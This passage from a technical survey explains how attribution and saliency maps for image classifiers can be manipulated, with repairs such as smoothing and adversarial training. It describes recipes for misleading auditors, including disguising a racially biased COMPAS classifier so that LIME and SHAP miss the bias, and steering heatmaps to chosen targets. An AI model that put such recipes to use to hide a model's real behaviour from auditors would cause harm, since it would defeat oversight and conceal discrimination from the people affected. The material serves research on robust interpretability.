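A prediction can also have an explanation in terms of the training data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate how much the error on a test image would change if one training image counted for slightly more in training. With $L$ the network's error and $\theta$ its adjustable numbers, the influence of a training example $z_i$ on a test example $z_t$ is

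$$I(z_i, z_t) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_t)^\top\, H_\theta^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i)$$

The two gradients measure how each example's error changes with the network's parameters. The matrix $H_\theta$ holds the second derivatives of the average training error, and its inverse accounts for how readily those parameters would shift in training. The training images with the highest influence serve as the explanation.

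Koh and Liang had used this formula to attack predictions. They could flip the network's answer on 77% of 591 test images by making invisible changes to two training images for each test image. Ghorbani and colleagues left the training data and the network alone and changed the test image, aiming to change the explanation while keeping the answer. The test image affects only the first factor in the formula, so the attack is simple enough to carry out in one step. They moved each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the combined influence of the three most influential training images.

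Ghorbani and colleagues took an Inception v3 network pretrained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer, on 1,000 pictures of roses and sunflowers. It reached 97.5% accuracy. They attacked 200 test images. At $\epsilon = 8$, on average, only about two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five, and the influences before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated. After random changes of about the same size, the rank correlation was 0.8.

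In one case, the network correctly recognised a sunflower, and the most influential training images showed sunflowers and yellow petals. After the attack, the network was even more confident in that answer, but the most influential images showed pink and red roses. In another case, the attack almost reversed the order of influence, so the training images that had helped the prediction most now appeared to harm it most.

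The network's answer stayed the same, and its confidence changed by less than 5% on average, even under the strongest attack. But the ranking of training images became very different, which means that the features inside the network had changed considerably too. When only the last layer is trained, the test image can affect the ranking only through the features that the frozen layers pass on.

*Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) reports that adding noise to the training data, or removing a few examples from it, can also alter influence rankings significantly. It therefore gives a range for each example's influence instead of a single value.

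### Why a small change can have a large effect

Ghorbani and colleagues explain fragility through the curvature of the network's output. Let $S(x)$ be the score for the predicted class, so that the simple gradient map comes from $\nabla S(x)$. A small change $\delta$ alters the gradient by approximately

$$\nabla S(x + \delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta, \qquad H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 S}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}$$

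$H$ is the Hessian, and its entry $H_{ij}$ measures how much changing pixel $j$ changes the score's sensitivity to pixel $i$. The gradient can be fragile only if the score has some curvature. A linear model with score $S = w^\top x$ has a Hessian of zero, so its gradient is $w$ for every input.

The simplest curved model is a single unit, $S = g(w^\top x)$, where $g$ is a smooth function. Its gradient is $g'(w^\top x)\,w$, and the relative change in the gradient for feature $i$ is

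$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla S)_i} = \frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}\; w^\top\delta$$

An attacker can make $w^\top\delta$ as large as possible by moving each input in the direction of its weight's sign, which gives $w^\top\delta = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Suppose the weight vector has length 1 and all $d$ weights are the same size. Each weight is then $1/\sqrt{d}$, and their sum is $\sqrt{d}$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$:

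| Number of inputs, $d$ | $w^\top\delta$ |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 picture) | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 1 |
| 150,528 (a 224-by-224 colour photograph) | 3.9 |

No input moves by more than 0.01, but many small movements add up. This agrees with the greater resistance of the smaller CIFAR-10 pictures, although the two experiments also used different networks. The growth depends on the weights being spread over many inputs. If one input had all the weight, the sum would be 1 however large the picture was. The approximation also becomes unreliable when $w^\top\delta$ is as large as 3.9.

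The one-unit model explains why many inputs make gradients unstable in size, but not why the attacks changed the order of the pixels. The right-hand side of the formula does not contain $i$, so every feature's score changes by the same factor, which normalisation removes. The normalised map is $|w_i| / \sum_j |w_j|$ both before and after the change, so the change affects neither the rank correlation nor the top-1,000 intersection.

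Reordering needs at least two units. With $S = v_1\, g(w_1^\top x) + v_2\, g(w_2^\top x)$, the gradient is

$$\nabla S = v_1\, g'(w_1^\top x)\, w_1 + v_2\, g'(w_2^\top x)\, w_2$$

This is a mixture of two patterns, $w_1$ and $w_2$, in proportions that depend on the input. Changing the input can strengthen one pattern and weaken the other, which changes the ranking of the pixels. Because the input has many pixels, a small change to each one can shift the proportions a lot. The maximum function is an extreme case, in which the unit for $x_1 - x_2$ switches off completely.

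Changing the explanation without changing the prediction also requires more than one unit. In the one-unit model, the input change that most affects the gradient also most affects the score. Ghorbani and colleagues show that these changes differ in a two-layer network whose units have weight vectors at right angles. The gradient then changes fastest along the weight vector of a single unit, while the score changes fastest along the gradient, which combines the weight vectors of all the units. If 100 units contributed equally to the gradient, the angle between the two directions would be about 84 degrees.

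Ghorbani, Abid and Zou measured the angle between the input direction that most changes the map and the one that most changes the score for 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. They first retrained their network with softplus, because the Hessian of a ReLU network is zero almost everywhere. The two directions were generally close to perpendicular. This isn't surprising, since two random directions in a 3,072-dimensional space are also close to perpendicular, but it helps explain the attacks, because a change in the direction that most affects the map has little immediate effect on the score.

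In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues suggest limiting the size of the weights during training. For a fully connected network, they derive an upper limit on how fast the gradient can change. They square the largest singular value of each layer's weight matrix, multiply it by a constant for the layer's activation function, and then multiply the results across layers. They call the calculation suggestive, because such limits are usually far from the true value. The calculation also gives no finite limit for ReLU, whose slope jumps. Dombrowski and colleagues later derived a limit based on curvature.

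### Whether the map or the network is at fault

Ghorbani and colleagues think a gradient map can accurately measure the network's sensitivities both before and after the change, because the sensitivities themselves change abruptly. They still consider this a problem for users, who often assume a map's explanation applies beyond the one picture. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, likewise argue that similar inputs should receive similar explanations, partly because people may use an explanation to predict what a model will do with inputs close to the original.

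A stronger objection is that the network may have reached the same label in a different way. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, point out that an unchanged label is weak evidence that the calculation stayed the same. Even a model that chose between two labels at random would keep the same label half the time. If the calculation has changed, a faithful explanation should change too.

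Ju and colleagues tested whether this happens in language models. They trained a model in two parts, one that selects about 20% of the words in a film review and another that judges from those words alone whether the review is positive. This design let them see which words the judgment was based on without using attribution, whose reliability was in dispute. The model was 85.6% accurate. They then replaced words in each review with near-synonyms, searching for versions that changed the selection as much as possible but kept the predicted label.

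After they changed 10% of the words, the old and new selections had an average similarity of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. For 31.8% of the reviews, they found a version in which the two selections had no words in common, even when synonyms counted as the same word, yet the second part of the model still gave the same answer. When they changed 20% of the words, this happened for 50.5% of the reviews.

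This shows that a small change can alter the evidence a model uses without altering its answer, but not how often that happened in the experiments on photographs. A model that must choose some words and discard the rest may also be more prone to abrupt changes than an ordinary network, which can use all of its input at once. Still, the llama's score rose from 55.4% to 99.8%, so it is hard to argue that only the explanation changed in that case. Ju and colleagues recommend testing attribution methods on networks that resist adversarial changes and excluding low-confidence predictions.

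Experiments with more robust networks support the view that much of the fragility comes from the network. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) added heavy random noise to images and compared the gradient maps before and after. For image classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes, the average rank correlation between the maps was about 36 times as high as for ordinary classifiers. A rank correlation can't exceed 1, so the average for the ordinary classifiers must have been below about 0.03. The explanation method was the same for both kinds of network. But the choice of method matters too. A small change to the inputs of the maximum function can flip the gradient while barely changing the Shapley values.

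These results do not show whether the original maps were faithful. Ghorbani and colleagues did not test networks with a known shortcut, and they did not remove the highlighted pixels to check the maps. An attack might have moved a map from the true cause of a prediction to a false one, or from one misleading region to another. Stability alone is not evidence of faithfulness either, because a method that produced the same heatmap for every picture would be perfectly stable but uninformative.

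The paper therefore gives no direct reason to reject the earlier findings about snow, source tags and hospital markers. No one had manipulated those pictures to mislead the researchers, and random changes mostly left the overall shape of a map intact. The strongest of those findings also did not depend on the map alone. Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the source tag out of a horse picture and directly observed the effect on the classification. The risk is greater when whoever supplies the images would benefit from a misleading explanation.

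### The attack on later networks

Other researchers soon adopted the iterative attack as a test. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) used it to compare ordinary networks with networks trained to keep their attributions stable. The attack requires full access to the network, which an outsider would rarely have.

*eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) removed that requirement with a one-step attack that needs only the network's predictions and explanations. To attack a picture of a dog, for example, the attacker finds the class that the network ranks second, perhaps "cat", and takes the picture that the network most confidently classifies as a cat. The attacker then computes the explanation for the cat picture and blends its highest-scoring pixels faintly into the dog picture.

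Pesce and colleagues tested the attack on ImageNet pictures with two networks, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. They attacked gradient maps, integrated gradients and a version of DeepLIFT that averages over several baselines. The attack changed the explanations more than random noise of the same strength did, and was more effective on the transformer. The cat pixels made up 3% to 15% of the blend. They acknowledge that the changes at the upper end of this range can be quite visible, so not all of their results meet the original condition that a person should see no difference.

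The original kind of attack still works on recent networks when the attacker has full access. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) applied it to six ImageNet networks, three of them transformers. They ran 100 steps from each of three starting points and required the prediction to stay the same. As in 2017, they smoothed the ReLU networks to compute the attack and evaluated the results on the original networks.

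The attack moved the integrated-gradients maps 1.8 to 3.7 times as far as the worst of 50 random changes under the same limit. In relative terms, the maps changed 41 to 117 times as much as the images. Myana and colleagues attribute this to irregular gradients, which standard training does nothing to smooth.

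## Other ways attribution methods fail, and attempts to repair them, 2017 to 2026

The attacks of Ghorbani, Abid and Zou altered the input image but not the network. Attribution methods can also fail when something else changes, such as the numbers that encode the pixels, the network's weights or the whole model. These failures help show how much the network, the attribution method and the way researchers compare attribution maps each contribute to the problem.

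### A shift that the network cancels

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with black pixels encoded as 0 and white pixels as 1. They then built a second network for an encoding in which black is −1 and white is 0. The two networks have the same weights $w$. Only the constants $b$ in the first layer differ, and they cancel the shift $m$ exactly:

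$$w^\top (x + m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b$$

Every neuron therefore receives the same value as before, and both networks classify 98.3% of the digits correctly. Only the numbers that represent black and white differ.

To see the effect on the maps, suppose the score is $2x_1 + x_2$ and the picture has one white pixel and one black pixel, $(1, 0)$. In the new encoding, the picture is $(0, -1)$ and the score is $2x_1 + x_2 + 3$. The score is 2 in both encodings.

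| Method | Black = 0, white = 1 | Black = −1, white = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | (2, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. It gives the only non-zero score to the white pixel in the first encoding and to the black pixel in the second. Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern on the digits. Gradient maps were identical for the two networks, but the maps from gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros differed between them.

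Integrated gradients gives different maps because zero means black in one encoding and white in the other, so the method compares the digit with a different picture. A user who moves the baseline together with the data gets the same map both times, but has to know about the shift to do so. To show what can happen otherwise, Kindermans and colleagues shifted each pixel by its own amount, so that the shift formed a checkerboard. The checkerboard then appeared in the heatmaps from gradient times input, from LRP, and from integrated gradients with every baseline they tried. They also built a shift from a hand-drawn cat. Someone who controls the preprocessing can therefore influence the map without changing any predictions.

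### Maps from untrained networks

A saliency map can help someone audit a network only if it depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the map with the original at each stage. Second, they shuffled the training labels and trained another network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network did no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

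Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation did worst, producing maps that stayed almost the same however many layers were random. It computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero each time it passes back through a ReLU, which makes the maps sharp and attractive. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies these maps by a Grad-CAM map, also failed. Adebayo and colleagues compared the results with the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a network, and the two looked strikingly alike.

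Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score remained similar. The ranking by signed score lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline persists because every score contains the pixel's difference from the baseline as a factor, whatever the weights are. Someone looking at an unsigned heatmap could mistake the shape of the bird for evidence about the network.

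Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images had confounded the test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and an untrained network's map may well highlight it too. Similarity between the two maps would then be weak evidence about the method.

They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should ignore part of the picture. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the addition. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the relevant object, and both produced different-looking maps for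 untrained networks. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that both methods pass, and that the test may be too weak to distinguish between them.

Searching for shortcuts is more like these two-object tasks than like MNIST, since the question is usually whether a network uses the cow or the grass. That counts in favour of guided backpropagation. But the original result still matters for an auditor with ordinary photographs, because they could get a convincing map from a network that had learned nothing.

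Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised the scoring. Adebayo and colleagues had used several measures of similarity, among them the structural similarity index (SSIM). The index multiplies a factor that compares the average values of two patches, $A$ and $B$, by a factor that compares their patterns. Leaving out a small constant above and below the line, the second factor is

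$$\frac{2\,\text{cov}(A, B)}{\text{var}(A) + \text{var}(B)}$$

If the two patches are unrelated noise, their covariance is zero, so the index is close to zero. The sanity check counts low similarity as success, so a method that drew a new random map every time would get an excellent score. Gradients of ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they did so well.

Binder and colleagues also found that a partly random network keeps some of its old behaviour. When they randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, whose skip connections carry signals around each layer, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original scores, so a faithful map should stay similar too. Even without skip connections, strong signals from the untouched lower layers tend to dominate in the random layers that follow. For example, one group of features may be ten times as active as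 another of the same size, with both feeding into a neuron with random weights. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's has only about a 3% chance of matching or exceeding it.

In a different test, Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and recorded how far the network's score for the class fell. Guided backpropagation and LRP did substantially better than the gradient and integrated gradients, almost the reverse of the order in the sanity checks. Several of these researchers had helped to develop LRP, and they concede that blurring produces unnatural pictures. They accept that maps should depend on the weights, but recommend using the sanity checks only as pass-or-fail tests, without ranking the methods that pass.

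The same problem affects other tools for studying networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses reported brain activity that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for testing thousands of locations at once. The paper describes a similar experiment in which 300 sentences from film reviews were fed to BERT, a language model, with completely random weights. Many of the model's internal activations correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative, and a simple classifier trained on those activations predicted the sentiment better than chance.

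Correcting for the number of comparisons should remove the individual correlations. The classifier's success is harder to dismiss, because a random network still turns different words into different activations, and a classifier can learn to use that information. The random network encodes the information without relying on it to judge sentiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing every finding with the same analysis of a randomised network. If a cue stands out equally in both networks, the finding is not evidence that the trained network learned to use it.

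### Models built to mislead an auditor

Developers who want to hide a shortcut can alter the model instead of its inputs. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) explains why this is possible for gradient maps. Real photographs occupy a thin part of the space of all possible pixel combinations. Two functions can give the same output for every real photograph and still have very different gradients, because the data do not constrain how the output changes when a picture is changed so that it falls outside that part.

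Suppose two pixels are equal in every real picture, and consider the model

$$f_c(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + c\,(x_2 - x_1)$$

On real pictures the second term is zero, so $c$ has no effect on any prediction. The gradient is $(1-c,\; c)$. With $c = 0$ the map highlights the first pixel, and with $c = 1$ it highlights the second. A developer could therefore choose $c$ to produce the map an auditor wants to see. Each map correctly shows how its model reacts to a small change in one pixel alone, but real pictures never change in that way. A milder version of the problem arises without manipulation, because training leaves part of the gradient undetermined.

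LIME and SHAP (the family of methods that estimates Shapley values) also depend on unrealistic inputs, because they alter a record and observe the model's output. Slack and colleagues exploited this in 2020, and *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated one of their experiments on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The attacker starts with a classifier that discriminates by race, then trains a detector to distinguish real records from the altered ones that LIME or SHAP would produce. The final model applies the biased classifier to real records and a harmless classifier to altered ones. Every real defendant therefore gets the biased decision, but the explanation mostly reflects the harmless classifier.

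LIME and SHAP correctly ranked race as the most important feature of the openly biased classifier. For the disguised model, they assigned the importance to features uncorrelated with race. Chauhan and colleagues, who used the original code, got nearly identical results. How well the disguise worked depended on the detector's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1. LIME worked until the F1 score reached about 0.75 and then failed abruptly, while SHAP began to fail at around 0.5 and got gradually worse. Multiplying the two methods' scores delayed the failure and made it less abrupt. But Chauhan and colleagues did not train a detector against the combined method, so its advantage might disappear if an attacker did.

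This attack is more serious for audits than a manipulated photograph because it covers every input at once. It could also defeat some tests that don't use attribution. If a detector can recognise altered records, another might recognise a photograph whose source tag has been cut out.

### Steering a map towards a chosen picture

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou had moved a map's bright regions, in some cases towards an area they chose. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) reproduced a whole target map in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. Their opening example is a photograph altered so that its heatmap spells out a sentence about having been manipulated. In the main experiments they took two random ImageNet photographs, such as a dog and a cat, and altered the first until its map matched the second's.

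They searched for a picture $x'$ that minimises

$$\lVert h(x') - h^t \rVert^2 + \gamma\, \lVert g(x') - g(x) \rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the map, $h^t$ is the target map, and $g$ is the list of the network's outputs for all classes. The first term pulls the map towards the target. The second keeps all the outputs close to their original values, which is stricter than keeping only the label. $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two terms. The median change in the outputs was around 0.001.

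Dombrowski and colleagues tested this attack on 100 images for each of six attribution methods, including integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets, and the altered images looked like the originals. Results were comparable on three other network architectures and on CIFAR-10.

They explain this with the surface formed by all pictures that have the same score for the predicted class. The gradient at any picture is perpendicular to this surface, so where the surface bends sharply, a short move along it changes the gradient's direction a lot while the score stays constant. On a circle of radius 0.01, for example, a move of 0.01 along it turns the perpendicular by about 57 degrees.

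For networks with a smooth activation function, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that

$$\lVert h(p) - h(p_0) \rVert \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\; d(p, p_0)$$

In this formula $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature near the picture. The distance $d$ runs along the surface, so it can be long even when the two pictures look almost the same. The constant $C$ depends on the weights, and $\beta$ controls the sharpness of softplus, the smooth substitute for a ReLU from the previous section:

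$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

A large $\beta$ makes this function nearly identical to a ReLU, with a sharp bend at zero that becomes rounder as $\beta$ decreases. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ from the previous section is the extreme case of a sharp bend. The points where it equals 1 form a right-angled corner, where the gradient turns by 90 degrees. Rounding the corner spreads this turn over a longer distance.

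This suggests a repair, which Dombrowski and colleagues call β-smoothing. The original ReLU network still makes the prediction, but a copy with softplus units and a $\beta$ of around 1 produces the map. Lowering $\beta$ recovered the original map on manipulated pictures. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but Dombrowski and colleagues found that map much harder to manipulate.

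### The method, the network or the measure

Some failures clearly come from the attribution method. Kindermans and colleagues compared two networks with the same weights and predictions and got different attribution maps, which only the method and its baseline can explain. Methods also disagree when nobody has manipulated anything. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. They trace many such disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline. Some disagreement is legitimate because methods can measure different quantities, such as sensitivity to a small change and total contribution relative to a black image.

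Sparse autoencoders, which translate a language model's internal activations into a short list of human-readable concepts, have a similar weakness. Li, Srinivas and colleagues found in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) that tiny changes to the input could alter those concepts in most of their tests without notably affecting the language model's activations. This suggests that the weakness is in the autoencoder.

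The argument that the network is at fault relies mainly on gradient maps, which can change abruptly between nearby inputs even when they are calculated exactly. But β-smoothing recovered the original maps from manipulated pictures without any retraining, which suggests that the network's behaviour over a small region around each picture had changed much less than the gradient at a single point. If so, even an exact gradient at one point is a poor way to find out what drove a prediction.

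Part of the reported fragility comes from the similarity measures, some of which, such as the top-1,000 intersection, depend on the exact position of each pixel. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 finding by Kamath, Deshpande and Balasubramanian that common measures react to random input changes in ways that reveal little about an attribution method's robustness. A less strict measure could count a pixel as retained if a top-scoring pixel lies near its old position. This would soften the earlier results for random noise, which mostly left the overall shape of the maps intact, but not cases where the map for a dog picture has changed into one for a cat.

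Kiourti and colleagues object to the choice of inputs as well. Two pictures that look alike to a person may not be alike to the network. In one example, they added noise of at most 0.05 to each pixel of an image, and the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. They propose testing an attribution method only on inputs that the network itself treats as similar. An altered picture $\tilde{x}$ qualifies if it lies within a fixed distance of the original and its score for the predicted class differs by no more than $\delta$. The method's robustness is the average distance between the maps:

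$$\text{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\,\lVert a(x) - a(\tilde{x}) \rVert_2$$

where $a$ is the attribution map and a lower value means more stable explanations. For each picture, they train a generative network to produce suitable variants.

On digits, small photographs and chest X-rays, the measure ranked the attribution methods in the same order for good networks as for deliberately undertrained ones. The order changed under an older measure, which placed integrated gradients last for a CIFAR-10 network with 83.9% accuracy but fourth for one with 56.9%.

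A measure that isolates the method from the network should give a consistent ranking, but consistency doesn't prove that OSR does this. A measure that favoured methods with small attribution scores could be just as consistent, and OSR as defined does not rescale the maps. The allowed difference in class score was also large. The example images use $\delta = 5$, enough to change the odds of the predicted class by a factor of about 150 if the other classes' scores stay the same. Even a very small difference would not guarantee that the network had used the same evidence, as Ju and colleagues' film-review model showed.

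### What smoothing and robust training achieve

SmoothGrad is older than β-smoothing and simpler. It adds random noise to the picture many times and averages the resulting maps:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \nabla F(x + \eta_k)$$

where $\eta_k$ is the noise in copy $k$. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1.01, 1.00)$, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 makes $x_1$ the larger number in about 53% of the copies. SmoothGrad therefore gives $x_1$ about 53% of the credit, and about 47% after the move to $(1.00, 1.01)$. The plain gradient would have gone from 100% to zero.

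Dombrowski and colleagues proved that for a network with a single layer, SmoothGrad with a suitable kind of noise gives exactly the same result as softplus smoothing (β-smoothing). For deeper networks, they observed that the two methods produced similar maps and similar resistance to attack. SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 passes through the network, while β-smoothing needs one. But SmoothGrad can't correct flaws in the attribution method it is applied to. When Kindermans and colleagues applied it to gradient times input, the constant shift still changed the maps.

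Increasing stability in this way can reduce accuracy. In Kiourti and colleagues' tests, SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity. Integrated gradients was less stable but had higher fidelity. They measured fidelity by setting random groups of pixels to a baseline value and checking whether the change in output matched each group's total score. Replacing pixels creates unusual images, so the fidelity scores are uncertain.

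A stable attribution map can still be wrong, as with the maximum function. The function treats its two inputs alike, so swapping them should swap their scores. Softplus smoothing of the ReLU version from the previous section gives $x_1$ 69% of the credit at $(1.01, 1.00)$ and 68% at $(1.00, 1.01)$. The map hardly changes, but $x_1$ appears about twice as important as $x_2$ at both points. The imbalance comes from how the two ReLUs are connected. SmoothGrad avoids it here because it uses only the original function's gradients.

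Other repairs change how the network learns. Attribution regularisation adds a penalty to the training error whenever a small change to the input would alter the map:

$$\text{error}(x) + \lambda \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} D\big(I(x),\, I(x + \delta)\big)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalises an unstable map. Related methods penalise large gradients directly. Ross and Doshi-Velez found in 2018 that this made networks both more robust and easier to interpret, according to *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026). Kiourti and colleagues warn that training networks to keep their maps stable under known attacks prepares them for the same inputs that later tests use.

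Adversarial training aims at stable predictions and affects the maps indirectly. At each step it finds the small change to a training picture that most increases the network's error, and trains the network on the altered picture. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps. The results for gradient maps on two of their three datasets were:

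| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10: sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10: instability relative to output | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette: accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| ImageNette: sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ImageNette: instability relative to output | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Sparsity is close to 1 when a few pixels have almost all the credit. The instability measure is the change in the map relative to the change in the network's output, so it can rise just because adversarial training makes the output steadier. When Bhusal and colleagues instead compared maps before and after adding noise to the picture, adversarial training made the maps more stable, and blurring made them more stable still.

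Blurring reduced the relative instability in every comparison, but never quite to the level of the ordinary network. The loss of accuracy was also large, at about 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 26 to 30 on ImageNette. In one study, 65 participants rated the maps from the blurred networks as more sufficient and trustworthy. These ratings measure how convincing a map is, and earlier work on guided backpropagation had shown that even an untrained network can produce a convincing map.

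Lunk and colleagues explain why adversarial training makes gradient maps sparser. If an attacker can move every pixel by up to $\epsilon$, the largest possible change in a nearly linear score is

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \nabla f(x)^\top \delta = \epsilon \sum_i \left| \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

Training against this attacker therefore works like a penalty on the sum of the absolute gradients, which favours gradients concentrated on a few pixels. The gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$ have the same length, but their sums are 1 and 1.42, so the attacker can do more damage to a network with the second gradient.

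Their proof covers two-layer ReLU networks and a close variant of adversarial training, in the limit of unlimited data, unlimited width and vanishing attacks. In experiments on deeper networks, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, adversarial training lowered the sum of the gradients and made the maps sparser. When the attacker's change was limited in total length instead of per pixel, training did not increase Hoyer sparsity, one of the two sparsity measures they used. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the formula then penalises the gradient's length, and that penalty does not favour concentrating the gradient on a few pixels.

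The sparser map describes the retrained network and may not describe the one someone wanted to audit. The penalty also doesn't distinguish core features from spurious ones, and a small source tag already covers only a few pixels. Lunk and colleagues add that the penalty favours networks whose gradient is exactly zero for many pictures, particularly those far from the boundary between two classes. A zero gradient is stable under small changes, but the network may still rely on the grass in such a picture.

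## Texture, backgrounds and invisible patterns in image models, 2018 to 2026

A heatmap that is bright over a cat doesn't show whether the network used the cat's outline or its fur. Many researchers used to assume the outline mattered most, because they thought networks combined edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) rely more on shape or on surface texture.

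Geirhos and colleagues first found that the networks recognised greyscale photographs about as well as colour ones, but did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings. This result is hard to interpret, since a network trained on photographs may fail on a line drawing simply because it doesn't look like a photograph. They therefore made cue-conflict images, which still resembled photographs but had the shape of one object and the texture of another.

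1. They collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, car and bottle.
2. They collected 48 pictures of textures, three for each category. For animals these were mostly skin or fur. For manufactured objects they often showed many copies side by side, such as rows of bottles. They kept only object and texture pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly.
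3. A style-transfer program, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, combined them into 1,280 images, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. The analysis left out the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category.

Ten people saw each image briefly and clicked on one of 16 category icons. The networks chose among the same 16 categories. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that matched either cue:

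$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

For example, ResNet-50 classified a cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant.

To find out whether the networks' design or their training data caused this, Geirhos and colleagues replaced the texture of every ImageNet picture with the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised pictures had a shape bias of 81%, so its design did not prevent it from using shape. It also worked well on ordinary photographs, where the right class was among its five best guesses 82.6% of the time. For a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs and tested on the stylised pictures, the figure was 16.4%.

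Geirhos and colleagues suggested that networks trained on ImageNet rely on texture as a shortcut. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain most outlines, had the right class among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. It scored only 10.0% when trained and tested on stylised ones. If local patterns are enough to classify most of ImageNet, ordinary training does little to make a network learn anything else.

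### How training produces the bias

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) looked for the cause in more detail in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They first trained networks on images whose shape and texture conflicted, with either the shape or the texture as the correct answer. The fairest comparison used large letters made of small copies of another letter, because both cues were letters and differed only in size. AlexNet and ResNet-50 both learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

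The bias toward texture came partly from random cropping, a routine step in training. Programs usually cut a random piece out of each training picture, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarge it. A small piece of a cat picture often shows fur but seldom the whole outline. When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

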